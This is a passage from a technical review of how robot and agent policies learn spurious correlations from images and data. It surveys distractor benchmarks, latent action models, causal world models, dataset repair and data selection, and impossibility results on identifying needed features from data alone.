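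In a test on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot had to reach a goal in a furnished room, past two televisions playing random YouTube videos. After 15,000 training steps, it succeeded in 62.5% of attempts with RePo and in none with Dreamer, a well-known method that learns by reconstructing images. This comparison covers only one amount of training, so it doesn't show whether Dreamer would have caught up with more.

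In another simulated experiment, agents trained against still backgrounds were switched to video backgrounds. Retraining only the image encoder, with the help of ten pairs of matching recordings, restored nearly all their performance within 50,000 steps. Most of the loss must have been in the encoder, since the rest of the agent worked again without retraining.

The following year, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues published *DMC-VB*, a simulated benchmark that varies the distractors while keeping the task and the amount of data the same, at a million steps per dataset. The still version adds a background picture, a random camera position and a random body colour. The moving version uses a video as the background and also moves the camera. The researchers tested policies on distractors not seen in training. For comparison, they also trained policies on the true state of the body, such as its joint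 angles and speeds. The table shows returns for policies that imitate an expert.

| Simulated body | True state | Clean images | Still distractors | Moving distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

The same kinds of distractor reduced the walker's return by 4% and the cheetah's by 62%, so their effect on one task doesn't reliably predict their effect on another. The distractors never affect the right action here, and the body remains visible, so in principle more data could close these gaps. Ortiz and colleagues found that reducing the expert data lowered performance most on hard tasks and with distractors, which is consistent with distractors slowing learning. But scores at a million steps don't show how much data the cheetah would need, or whether this method would ever close the gap.

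The choice of demonstrator also mattered. With moving distractors, policies that imitated a half-trained cheetah scored 417, more than those that imitated the expert. For the humanoid, imitators of the half-trained agent scored 238, compared with 82 for imitators of the expert. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the weaker demonstrators visited a wider range of situations, so their imitators were less likely to encounter unfamiliar ones.

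Freezing the encoder revealed large differences between ways of training it. On the walker with moving distractors, a policy trained together with its encoder reached a return of 913. With a frozen encoder, the return was 883 if the encoder had been trained to predict actions, but only 294 if it had been trained to reproduce the image, compared with 932 on clean images. Decoders trained on the frozen encoders showed that the one trained to reproduce the image had preserved the scene well but the state of the body badly. Predicting actions worked here because the task depends only on the agent's own body, but in *catcher* the same objective failed to preserve information about the falling fruit.

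Recordings by weaker policies, which are easier to obtain than expert ones, can also meet part of the need for data. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on a large set of recordings by poor and mediocre policies, froze the encoders, and then used them to train policies on just 20 expert recordings. These policies did better than ones trained on the 20 recordings alone, especially with distractors. The weaker recordings helped train the encoders, but adding them to the imitation data made policies worse.

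### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Video is plentiful, but most of it doesn't record which actions produced the movement. A latent action model tries to infer them. LAPO, on which many later models build, trains two networks together:

1. An inverse model receives two consecutive frames and outputs a list of numbers, the latent action.
2. A forward model receives the first frame and the latent action, and predicts the second frame.

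Training minimises the error in the predicted frame. Engineers then train a policy to produce latent actions, and use a few labelled recordings to train a decoder that converts the latent actions into real commands.

If only the robot moves, the latent action has to describe the robot's movement. If people and traffic also move, describing them may reduce the error more. This mistake is harder to notice when background motion is correlated with the robot's action. For example, pedestrians and a delivery robot both start moving when the signal turns green, so a latent action that describes the pedestrians also predicts what the robot did. A policy trained on that latent action could fail at a crossing with no pedestrians.

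Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the damage in simulation. They recorded 5,000 episodes for each of four moving bodies, with background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours. A score of 1 meant matching a policy that imitated the same recordings with every action labelled. This comparison separates the effect of inferring actions badly from the difficulty of the images. LAPO did worse than a policy that imitated only the few labelled recordings.

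They then changed LAPO in several ways, such as enlarging the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192 to make room for the true action along with everything else. A linear probe could now recover the true action eight times as accurately, but the policies' scores at most doubled. A policy trained on these latent actions has to imitate all the background motion too, and may learn spurious correlations from it.

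True action labels helped much more. An added training term taught the latent action to predict the real one wherever a label existed. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the average score reached 0.44, and the supervision improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. The usual procedure already needs those labels for its decoder, so using them earlier requires no extra labelling. Labels also made small latent actions workable. Shrinking them from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without.

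Performance was still less than half of what full labelling achieved. When the unlabelled video showed three other bodies, using the labels early helped again, but did no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. Nikulin and colleagues also tuned the methods using the true actions, which someone with unlabelled video would not have, so the reported scores are probably too high.

A year later, in *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) tried to do without action labels. Their method, MaskLAM, uses SAM, a general-purpose image segmentation model, to find the pixels that show the agent. It then counts the forward model's errors only on those pixels, so describing the background no longer reduces the training error. Both networks still receive the whole image. The table gives results on four simulated bodies. A return of 1 matches the return of the expert that made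 the recordings, and a lower probe error means that the latent action contains more information about the true one.

| Method | Return, clean | Return, distractors | Probe error, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.511 |
| MaskLAM, masks from SAM | 0.493 | 0.358 | 0.233 |
| MaskLAM, perfect masks | 0.513 | 0.378 | 0.206 |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method with action labels | 0.608 | 0.566 | 0.216 |

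Distractors reduced LAPO's return by about two-thirds. MaskLAM recovered much of this loss, and imperfect masks did little harm. But training with perfect masks and training with action labels gave nearly the same probe error and very different returns, so probe error again doesn't fully predict return. These returns aren't comparable with the score of 0.44, because the two papers use different reference policies and sets of background videos.

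MaskLAM assumes that the agent's actions and the distractions appear in different parts of the image. A changing body colour partly breaks this assumption. The agent must also be visible, and a delivery robot hardly appears in the video from its own camera. Even in footage from across the street, the mask would leave out the effect of switching on the headlights, since most of the change is on the road.

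*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), explains the problem mathematically. The forward model has to predict the next background, but only the inverse model receives the frame that shows it, so that information can reach the forward model only through the latent action. They prove that, if the networks are linear and the background varies in enough ways, every latent action that minimises the prediction error depends on the next background.

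The strength of this interference is

chance that the background changes × average squared change in the encoder's output when it does.

If the background changes in half the frames and the average squared change in those frames is 4, the interference is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the robot's own action contributes only 1, a small latent action will mostly describe the background. An engineer can rarely stop background traffic but can choose a different encoder. One that is half as sensitive to the background reduces the average squared change to 1 and the interference to 0.5.

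The same analysis shows why labels help. When one movement is filmed against two backgrounds, the model may produce two different latent actions. The average squared difference between the parts of them that predict the label is at most six times the error in predicting the label, plus three times the amount by which the label itself depends on the background. A true action label doesn't depend on the background, so the last term is zero. The bound covers the whole latent action only if the label contains at least as many numbers as the latent action, and it contains far fewer than the latent action's 8,192.

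Lee and colleagues checked the theory on Bridge V2, a set of real robot recordings. They gave a trained model a first frame showing one robot and a second frame edited to show another. The forward model then drew the second robot, so the latent action had carried that robot's appearance. In a separate experiment on this data, action labels cut the error in recovering the hand's movement from 0.419 to 0.120, but they did not run the resulting policies on a physical robot. In a simulated running task, labels raised the return from 0.05 to 0.15 of the reference level, and an estimate of how each part of the image moves raised it to 0.18, so the policies were still poor despite large relative gains.

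### Spurious variables in a learned world model

An engineer can also use a fixed set of recordings to train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the agent's policy on the model's predictions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained only on rainy days, which predicts that a car will slow down when the wipers come on.

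In such data the wipers may predict slowing about as well as the brake does, so that many weightings of the two fit equally well. Standard training penalises large weights, so it tends to spread the weight over both. The model then makes errors whenever the driver brakes with the wipers off or runs the wipers without braking.

The paper proves an upper limit on how far a policy's value in the learned model can be from its true value. The limit is a sum of three parts, all of which grow when distant rewards count for more:

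- The first grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data.
- The second is the error that would remain if the model used only true causes.
- The third grows with the density of spurious variables and with the strength of their correlation with the true causes.

The density is the share of the model's possible links that are spurious. A model with four state variables and one action has 4 × 5 = 20 possible links from an input to a predicted variable. If five are spurious, the density is 25%. If ten are spurious, the density is 50% and the third part doubles. With no spurious links, the strength of the correlation has no effect.

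The proof assumes a linear model, bounded states and rewards, a policy close to the one that collected the data, and knowledge of the true causal structure, which engineers usually lack. The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that each additional spurious variable makes a real policy worse.

This limit does not depend on the amount of data. Another thousand recordings from rainy days would not change it, but recordings of wipers running while the car keeps its speed would lower it by weakening the correlation. A learning curve can therefore flatten even when the representation contains every needed factor.

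The experiments, all in simulation, partly support this. In a toy driving task, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one restricted to links they had estimated to be causal. With data from random driving, the restricted model led to an average return of 68.1, against −30.3 for the ordinary one. With varied data saved during a policy's training, the gap was smaller, at 86.2 against 46.2. With data from a single half-trained driver, both failed, at −58.9 and −50.1 respectively, because removing the spurious links could not make up for situations missing from the data.

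## Repairing the dataset

An engineer who knows which factor a policy ignores can correct a wrong label, collect or generate recordings that break a spurious correlation, or drop or reweight existing recordings. Correcting the label usually takes the least work and should come first. If training still removes signal colour from the delivery robot's representation, new recordings of red signals won't help, because the encoder will discard the colour in those too.

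### Correcting the label

Suppose the engineers grouped signal colour with lighting and labelled lighting a nuisance. They can split the label, keeping ambient light as a nuisance and listing signal colour as a needed factor. They should also stop using any image alteration that changes the signal. These changes require no new recordings, but the engineers have to retrain whichever part of the network lost the colour or learned to ignore it. Leaving hue out of the colour jitter almost doubled the success rate of the robot arm that had to choose between a red and a blue ball.

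Correcting the labels does not change the recordings. If the engineers filmed every red signal in the rain, the policy can still respond to the rain instead of the signal, so they need data that shows red signals without rain or rain without red signals.

### Collecting linking examples

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all with the left camera, and 20 of it doing the same with a snack bag, all with the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. When they fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then swapped the cameras, the policy often moved the bag that had been paired with that camera in training instead of the one they had asked for.

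One repair was to add demonstrations with a third object, recorded with both cameras. Another was to use an image-generating model to show every recording from the other camera's position. The shortcut score is the human rating described earlier, where 0 means the robot always tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Success with cameras swapped | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
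| With a third object from both cameras | 0.75 | 0 |
| With generated views | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The third object connects the two halves of the data. Before it was added, the camera view determined the task, so the policy gained nothing from the instruction. With the third object, each view goes with two tasks, and the policy has to use the instruction or some other clue in the image to choose between them. If the two tasks are equally common in each view, the mutual information between view and task falls from 1 bit to 0.5, as in the earlier example of sub-datasets that share a task.

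Half a bit remains because the tissue bag still appears as a target only on the left and the snack bag only on the right. A policy could fit all the data by reading just enough to recognise the third object's task and otherwise going by the camera, and it would then fail the test as before. The data doesn't rule this out, so the score of 0 is an encouraging experimental result, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Perhaps, once the policy has to find a named object for one task, the simplest rule to learn is to do the same for the others.

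The experiment had only ten trials for each swapped pairing, and the success rates were 4, 15 and 11 out of 20, so the bridge's lead over generated views could easily be chance. It also lacked a comparison with the same number of extra recordings of the original pairings, which would show how much of the gain came from having more data.

The direct repair at the crossing is to film red signals on dry days and green ones in the rain. A bridge helps when the missing combination is hard to stage, since the robot arm never saw the swapped pairings in training. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) argues that new data should cover the responses where the current policy is fragile, so failed tests can guide what to record.

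For new datasets, Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and varying the others independently. They note that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in this controlled way. The advice is safe only if the fixed factors also stay fixed in use, because a policy trained with one camera position may always need that position.

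### Generating the missing combinations

Generated views are cheap because the recorded actions remain correct when only the viewpoint changes. Swapping objects is harder. Xing and colleagues recorded a banana with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the right camera and no tablecloth. They then edited the images in three steps:

1. A segmentation model cut out the target objects from the first image of every episode to make a library.
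2. For each image, the program erased the target and filled in the background behind it.
3. It pasted the other object in the same place and put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor.

The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator that imitates two parts of Open X-Embodiment. The researchers did not report success rates for this repair because accurate cutting and filling is difficult and they used a simplified version. The method keeps the original arm movement, which is correct only if the robot can grasp both objects the same way. If the watermelon needs a wider grip, a robot trained on the edited data will learn the wrong one.

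Another option is to keep the image and generate a new instruction with a matching action. *CAST* (2025) uses a vision-language model to do this for existing robot recordings, so that each scene appears with several tasks and an agent can no longer infer the instruction from the scene. Success roughly doubled in both navigation and manipulation, although the generated labels contain mistakes.

More varied images alone may not be enough. Kim and colleagues compared policies trained on altered videos with and without the invariance objective, and those trained without it did much worse on changed scenes.

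Generating data can also erase a needed factor. Suppose that half the crossing recordings show red with the action "wait", and half show green with "cross". A program picks half the images at random and recolours each signal red or green with equal probability, keeping the recorded action. The colour now agrees with the action in only 75% of images, and its information about the action drops from 1 bit to 0.19. If the program recolours every image, the colour gives no information about the action. The training data then contains as many red signals labelled "cross" as green ones, so the policy can do no better than ignore the colour.

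Recolouring a red signal green is useful if the program also changes the action from "wait" to "cross". The edit then produces a new example of the right rule, provided that nothing else in the scene, such as an approaching ambulance, requires the robot to wait. An engineer therefore has to check whether each alteration changes a needed factor and, if it does, either correct the action or discard the image.

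*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind for image classifiers. A generator edits an image to push the classifier towards a different answer, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the edit changed the feature that determines the correct answer. If it didn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise it discards the image. The teacher should accept an edit that only clears the rain and reject one that also turns the signal green. But a teacher who thinks signal colour is just lighting would accept both.

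### Altering states in reinforcement learning

When an agent learns from rewards, each altered state needs a new outcome as well as a new appearance. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in heavy traffic during the day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on the time of day and human habits, and neither causes the other, but the car can fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

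Their algorithm picks one variable of the current state at random and replaces its value with that of another recorded state. To choose the other state, it maximises

(difference in the chosen variable)² / (sum of squared differences in all the others).

A robot is 2 metres from the kerb, in the rain, at a red signal. Rain and red are coded as 1, and dry and green as 0. If the chosen variable is rain and every dry recording has a green signal, a dry state 2 metres from the kerb scores 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, and one 4 metres away scores 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The algorithm picks the higher-scoring state and copies only its weather. This produces a dry day with a red signal, a combination missing from the recordings.

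A learned model then predicts the reward and the next state, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience. A penalty for using many inputs is meant to make the model drop spurious ones. If rain and red lights always occurred together, however, the recordings don't show which one makes crossing dangerous. The model might keep rain as an input, drop the light, and predict a good reward for crossing on red in dry weather.

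Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks, scoring agents relative to an ordinary agent in its training conditions. When the correlations changed, the ordinary agent averaged 0.40 and theirs averaged 0.91. The scores were 0.56 and 0.99 on the brightness task, and 0.08 and 0.61 on a task where the positions of a door and its handle were linked. With the correlations unchanged, their agent averaged 0.98, so the extra robustness barely reduced performance. Agents trained with random noise added to their states sometimes did worse than the ordinary one, probably because small random changes rarely produce a new combination such as heavy traffic at night.

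The researchers warn that the swap can break true links as well as spurious ones. If the state contains both rain and the road's grip, the algorithm may pair rain with the grip of a dry road, and the robot may learn that rain does not affect braking. Altering between 20% and 70% of the data worked well, but above 80% the agent did badly even in its training conditions. In the experiments, each state was a short list of named quantities. With camera images, the algorithm would first need a way to separate the rain from the signal.

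### Dropping and reweighting demonstrations

Selection needs a way to decide which demonstrations are harmful, but no new images or recordings. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case in which a robot takes a book from a shelf. The robot can pull the book out horizontally if it stands alone, but if another book lies on top, it has to pull vertically to keep that book from falling.

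| Background | Target book alone | Another book on top |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
| Dark | 0 | 40 demonstrations |

Each movement occurs in 60 of the 120 demonstrations, but a policy could choose the right one in 100 of them by looking only at the background and pulling horizontally against white and vertically against dark. The trained policy succeeded 44% of the time when tested against a white background. It often pulled horizontally despite the book on top.

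To measure what each demonstration contributes, one could retrain the policy 120 times, leaving out a different demonstration each time. An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining:

1. Run the trained policy a number of times and record whether each run succeeds (+1) or fails (−1).
2. For each action in a run, estimate how much a slightly greater weight on each step of a demonstration would have raised the probability of that action. The estimate is −gᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated step, g is the gradient of the log-probability of the action in the run, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss.
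3. Add up these influences over the run and the demonstration, multiply by +1 or −1, and average over the runs, with a correction for their length.

Suppose a demonstration's total influence is 1 on each of two successful runs, 4 on one failed run and 2 on another. Without the correction for length, its score is (1 + 1 − 4 − 2) / 4 = −1. The demonstration raised the probability of the actions in the failed runs more than those in the successful ones, so it is a candidate for removal.

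On the bookshelf task, CUPID mainly removed demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, without anyone having to identify the background as the problem, and success rose to 84%. Reweighting could balance the two movements against the white background without discarding anything. Counting each of the 20 white-background demonstrations with a stacked book three times gives the same even split as dropping 40 of the 60 without one. Neither method can fill the empty cell in the table, a lone book against a dark background. The test always used a white background, so the 84% doesn't show what the robot would do in that case.

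Agia and colleagues used 25 runs for each real-robot task and 100 for each simulated one. The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. The estimates can be noisy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that summing influences over all test steps gave unstable scores, so it uses the largest influence on any single step instead.

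Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, select data without test runs or extra training. They start with a pretrained policy and a few demonstrations of a new task, and look for useful additions among recordings of other tasks. They prefer recordings where the policy represents the situation much as it does in the new task and its predicted action is wrong in the same direction. In one test, a small policy succeeded 16.9% of the time after training on the new tasks alone, 12.1% with all 2,114 other recordings added, and 18.0% with a selection of 450. A second policy's success rate rose from 15.1% to 19.6% with all the recordings added, and to 24.1% with the selection.

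### How selection can remove a needed factor

On the bookshelf task, a plausible filter can make a shortcut worse. Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones and keeps the demonstrations that the classifier labels successful. Because failures on this task tend to contain a stacked book, the classifier can learn to predict failure from the book. Filtering would then remove the demonstrations that teach the robot to pull vertically.

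Filters for tidy movement can fail in a similar way. In another task by Agia and colleagues, the robot learned to tuck a box under a shelf from 80 demonstrations of sliding it and 40 of lifting it into position first. They then redistributed the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. The lifting demonstrations were more varied and scored lower on the quality measures, and policies trained on the demonstrations these measures selected kept sliding the box. CUPID kept more of the lifting demonstrations and raised success to between 84% and 88%.

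CUPID can only measure how useful a demonstration is for situations that occur in its test runs. If none of the delivery robot's 25 runs includes a siren, the demonstrations with sirens contribute little to the score and may look disposable. CUPID also scores demonstrations one at a time, so each of ten siren recordings may seem unnecessary while the other nine remain, but dropping all ten would leave the robot with no examples of sirens. The engineer must decide how many demonstrations to drop. On one simulated task, training on about 15% of the data was enough, while on another, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

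Selecting recordings by the direction of errors carries a related danger. Suppose a policy ignores its instructions, and a candidate recording shows a familiar scene with a different task. The policy represents the two situations alike, but the correct actions differ, so the method of Jeong and colleagues may reject the recording. Although the recording may confuse the policy, the policy needs recordings like it to learn to read its instructions. Before deleting anything, an engineer should count how often each combination of the needed factors appears in the selected data and set a minimum for each.

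### Whether scale makes repair unnecessary

A larger model trained on more data might learn to ignore spurious correlations even if the dataset isn't repaired. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested this on 194 public vision-language models. The models classified images by matching them with written descriptions, without further training.

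They measured general accuracy on ImageNet and reliance on shortcuts on two other benchmarks. The task in CelebA is to predict hair colour, which correlates with gender. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as urban or country, while the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may each suggest the wrong answer. The score on both is the accuracy in the worst group, such as blond men in CelebA. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, where 1 means that the larger model or dataset always does better and 0 means no relation.

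| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger but otherwise matched model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

On UrbanCars, 12 of the matched comparisons showed a gain for the larger model and 13 a loss, so the last figure doesn't mean that larger models are reliably worse. It does suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem when there are several shortcuts. Model size correlated well with accuracy on images where both cues agreed with the answer (0.52) but poorly where both conflicted with it (0.16).

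Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on data quality. Models trained on a curated collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They go too far in attributing the whole gap to curation, because the models behind these averages also differ in design. Their own results include a counterexample, in which filtered and unfiltered data from the same pool, at the 1-billion scale, both gave 62.0% on UrbanCars, although filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3%. Filtering for general quality is evidently different from removing a particular correlation.

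These results apply only partly to agents. Many VLAs start from vision-language models and may inherit those models' weaknesses. But the models in the study had at most 3.6 billion parameters, and none chose actions or trained on recordings of behaviour, which add their own correlations. A classifier's wrong answer also doesn't show whether its representation lacks the information or the classifier just doesn't use it, and further training could fix the second problem.

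π0 provides more direct evidence. It had already trained on a large and varied robot dataset, but it still learned the camera shortcut from 40 demonstrations. Agia and colleagues also found that π0 did much better on the box task and a rope-tying task after training on data they had selected with a smaller policy. Pretraining at this scale did not teach it to ignore bad examples. Much larger robot policies might behave differently, but neither experiment tested any.

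### Verifying a repair

The engineer first checks the data by rebuilding the tables of factor combinations and their frequencies, then recalculating the mutual information between the needed factor and the nuisance. For example, adding twenty dry-day recordings of red signals to a thousand of the old kind fills the empty cell but barely weakens the correlation.

The next step is to test the policy on scenes that break the old pairing, scoring both task success and shortcut use, because policies tend to abandon a shortcut before they master the task. Ideally, the test uses combinations that the repair did not supply. The third-object experiment met this condition because its new data never showed the two bags from the swapped cameras. The generated views did show those combinations, so the same test gives weaker evidence of what that policy would do from a third camera position.

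The engineer also has to run the original tests and separately test each needed factor that the repair could have affected. After a change to colours, the robot should still stop when only the signal changes from green to red. After selection, it should still respond to sirens.

Small numbers of trials limit what these results can establish. CUPID's 84% was 21 successes in 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. A policy that takes no shortcut in 20 trials could still take one about 14% of the time. Results also vary between training runs. In one comparison by Jeong and colleagues, training on all the data gave an average success rate of 30.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Training on their selected data raised the average by 4.9 points, which is less than that standard deviation. An engineer who retrains once and sees a gain of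 that size may be seeing chance variation between runs.

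## Why spurious labels cannot be found from the data alone

No program can, in general, identify a dataset's spurious labels from the data alone, because the same recordings can fit two opposite accounts of which factor is needed. The repairs described so far therefore still depend on someone who knows which factors the agent needs.

### Two features that can trade places

Suppose a person steers the delivery robot at many crossings and always acts correctly, waiting in half of the recordings and crossing in the other half. The signal matches the right action in 80% of recordings, because an officer out of view overrules it in the rest. The weather also matches in 80%, with rain when the robot should wait and dry weather when it should cross, but only because of when the engineers recorded. Whether the weather matches is independent of whether the signal does. A learning algorithm receives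 the right action for each recording and two unnamed columns, A and B, one for the signal and one for the weather.

| Which column agrees with the right action | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Both | 64% |
| Only A | 16% |
| Only B | 16% |
| Neither | 4% |

If the engineers swap the column names, the two 16% rows trade places and the table stays the same. An algorithm that picks A as the needed feature will pick A whether A holds the signal or the weather, so the algorithm must be wrong in one of the two cases. Another million recordings would only make the estimates of the four percentages more precise. A person looking at the images would choose the signal at once, but only because they know about traffic, and the table doesn't contain that knowledge.

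Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, use these percentages to study how programs classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. They also show how dividing the data into groups can break the tie. Suppose two teams each made half of the recordings:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal agrees with the right action | 80% | 80% | 80% |
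| Weather agrees with the right action | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Only the weather's agreement changes between teams, so the signal is the better candidate for the needed feature. Without the team labels, this evidence disappears, because the pooled table would have been identical if the signal had agreed 90% of the time in one team and 70% in the other, and the weather 80% in both. Chen and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm fails on at least one of two such datasets.

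Comparing groups doesn't help if the weather agrees equally often in both. It also assumes that the needed feature is the stable one. If officers were more common in the second team's district, the signal's agreement could fall from 90% to 70% while the weather's stayed at 80%, and we would pick the weather by the same reasoning.

### The general impossibility result

One feature may be a better predictor than the other, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example based on coloured digits, a standard test in which a program classifies handwritten digits tinted red or green. Two different processes can produce the same pooled data:

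| Needed feature | Its agreement with the answer | Spurious feature | Its agreement in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% in both groups | Colour | 80% and 90% |
| Colour | 85% in both groups | Shape | 80% and 70% |

In both cases, shape agrees with the answer in 75% of the pooled images and colour in 85%. A program that always relies on the stronger feature is right in the second case and wrong in the first.

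Lin and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any pooled dataset of inputs and answers. They count the direct causes of the answer as the needed features. For data produced by one set of needed features, they construct another process that yields exactly the same data but has a spurious feature among the needed ones. With one feature of each kind, the construction works like this:

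1. Draw the spurious feature with the frequencies found in the data.
2. Draw the answer with the frequencies found for that value of the spurious feature.
3. Draw the originally needed feature with the frequencies found for that combination of spurious feature and answer.

If v is the needed feature, s the spurious one and y the answer, then P(s) × P(y|s) × P(v|s,y) = P(v,s,y). The left-hand side describes a process in which the answer depends directly on s, but it gives the same distribution as the original process, so no one can tell from the data which process produced them. Learning the needed features is therefore impossible without groups, further assumptions or additional information. Lin and colleagues compare this to a known limit on learning disentangled representations without supervision.

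Instead of using extra information, Chen and colleagues propose assuming that the same feature, needed or spurious, is the stronger predictor in every group. This rules out the 80% tie, where the weather is stronger than the signal for one team and weaker for the other. They say it also resolves the example by Lin and colleagues, but colour is the stronger predictor in every group in both versions, so someone still has to know whether the stronger feature is the needed one. In practice, the method by Chen and colleagues also relies on an assistant model and assumes that this model is sensitive to the spurious feature.

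### What extra information has to provide

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses additional information Z about each example, such as the time or place of recording. One network sorts the examples into groups using only Z. Another selects features of the input and predicts the answer from them. A penalty measures how much better separate classifiers for each group would do than one shared classifier. Training adjusts the groups to increase the penalty and the features to reduce it.

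The method needs Z to meet two conditions. H is uncertainty, as before, and ρ(Z) is a grouping based on Z.

- **The needed features stay stable:** H(y | v, ρ(Z)) = H(y | v) for every possible grouping. Once the needed features are known, the group reveals nothing more about the answer.
- **Every spurious feature changes somewhere:** for each spurious feature s, at least one grouping makes H(y | s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(y | s) by some fixed amount.

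In the pooled data from the two teams at the crossing, someone who knows only the weather has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the right action. Also knowing the team reduces this to 0.675 bits on average, so the penalty for the weather is 0.047 bits. For the signal, both figures are 0.722 bits, so the penalty is zero.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to select exactly the needed features. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, since ZIN drops a needed feature if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The main proof covers features that come as separate columns, and an extension covers linear mixtures of them. Deep networks that have to extract their features from images have no such guarantee.

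The recording date could be suitable information for the delivery robot, because it may be linked to the weather but doesn't itself determine whether the robot should cross. A record of where officers were on duty would be unsuitable, because an officer's presence directly changes the right action. Lin and colleagues advise against any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the answer. Their example is identifying land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data. On a continent absent from the training data, ZIN was right 66.1% of the time when it formed groups by location and 62.5% when it used climate, which itself helps predict land cover, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training.

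Suitable additional information can help. ZIN was tested on recognising smiles in photographs, where smiling was spuriously linked to gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% when given one additional attribute, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% when given seven. A method that received the gender labels reached 75.0%.

An engineer can't fully check the first condition from the data, because it refers to the needed features, which the method is trying to find. Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of how the recordings were produced.

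### Inferring the groups from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to do without such information. Their method, EIIL, infers the groups from the behaviour of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Give every training example an adjustable probability of belonging to group 1 or group 2. Adjust these probabilities so that the same output from the reference model goes with different correct answers in the two groups, as far as possible.
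3. Train a new model from scratch to use features whose relation to the answer is the same in both groups.

For the last step, Creager and colleagues often use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every group. The invariance training described earlier instead hides a labelled factor altogether.

Suppose the reference model at the crossing has learned to base its action on the weather. The most inconsistent split puts recordings where the weather agrees with the right action in one group and those where it disagrees in the other. Rain always means "wait" in the first group and "cross" in the second, while the signal agrees with the right action 80% of the time in both. The new model therefore correctly relies on the signal instead of the weather.

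If the reference model has learned to rely on the signal, the same steps produce the opposite result. One group contains the recordings where the signal was right, and the other contains those where the officer overruled it. Red means "wait" in the first group and "cross" in the second, while the weather matches the correct action 80% of the time in both, so the new model learns to use the weather and ignore the signal.

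The inferred groups are then a spurious label, since they mark a needed factor as something to ignore, even though no engineer mislabelled anything. An ordinary evaluation wouldn't reveal the mistake either. A robot that relies on the weather is right 80% of the time on new recordings of the same kind, the same as one that relies on the signal. Its accuracy falls to 50% only where the weather is unrelated to the right action.

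### When the reference model has learned the needed feature

Creager and colleagues tested this dependence with coloured digits. The program has to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 by shape. In the standard version, the researchers flip 25% of the answers at random, so shape agrees with the recorded answer 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it 85% of the time in training but 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the program learns mostly colour and gets 13.8% right in the test. IRM gets 65.5% using the original groups, and EIIL gets 68.4% without them.

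EIIL probably does better than IRM here because its groups differ more. Colour matches the answer 80% and 90% of the time in the original groups, but those rates can approach 0% and 100% in groups inferred from a model that relies on colour.

The researchers then varied the share of flipped answers, which changes how well shape predicts the answer but leaves colour at 85%.

| Answers flipped | Shape agrees | Colour agrees | Result of EIIL in the test |
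|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | Less than 80% | 85% | As good as IRM with the original groups, or better |
| 10–20% | 80–90% | 85% | Worse than IRM, better than ordinary training |
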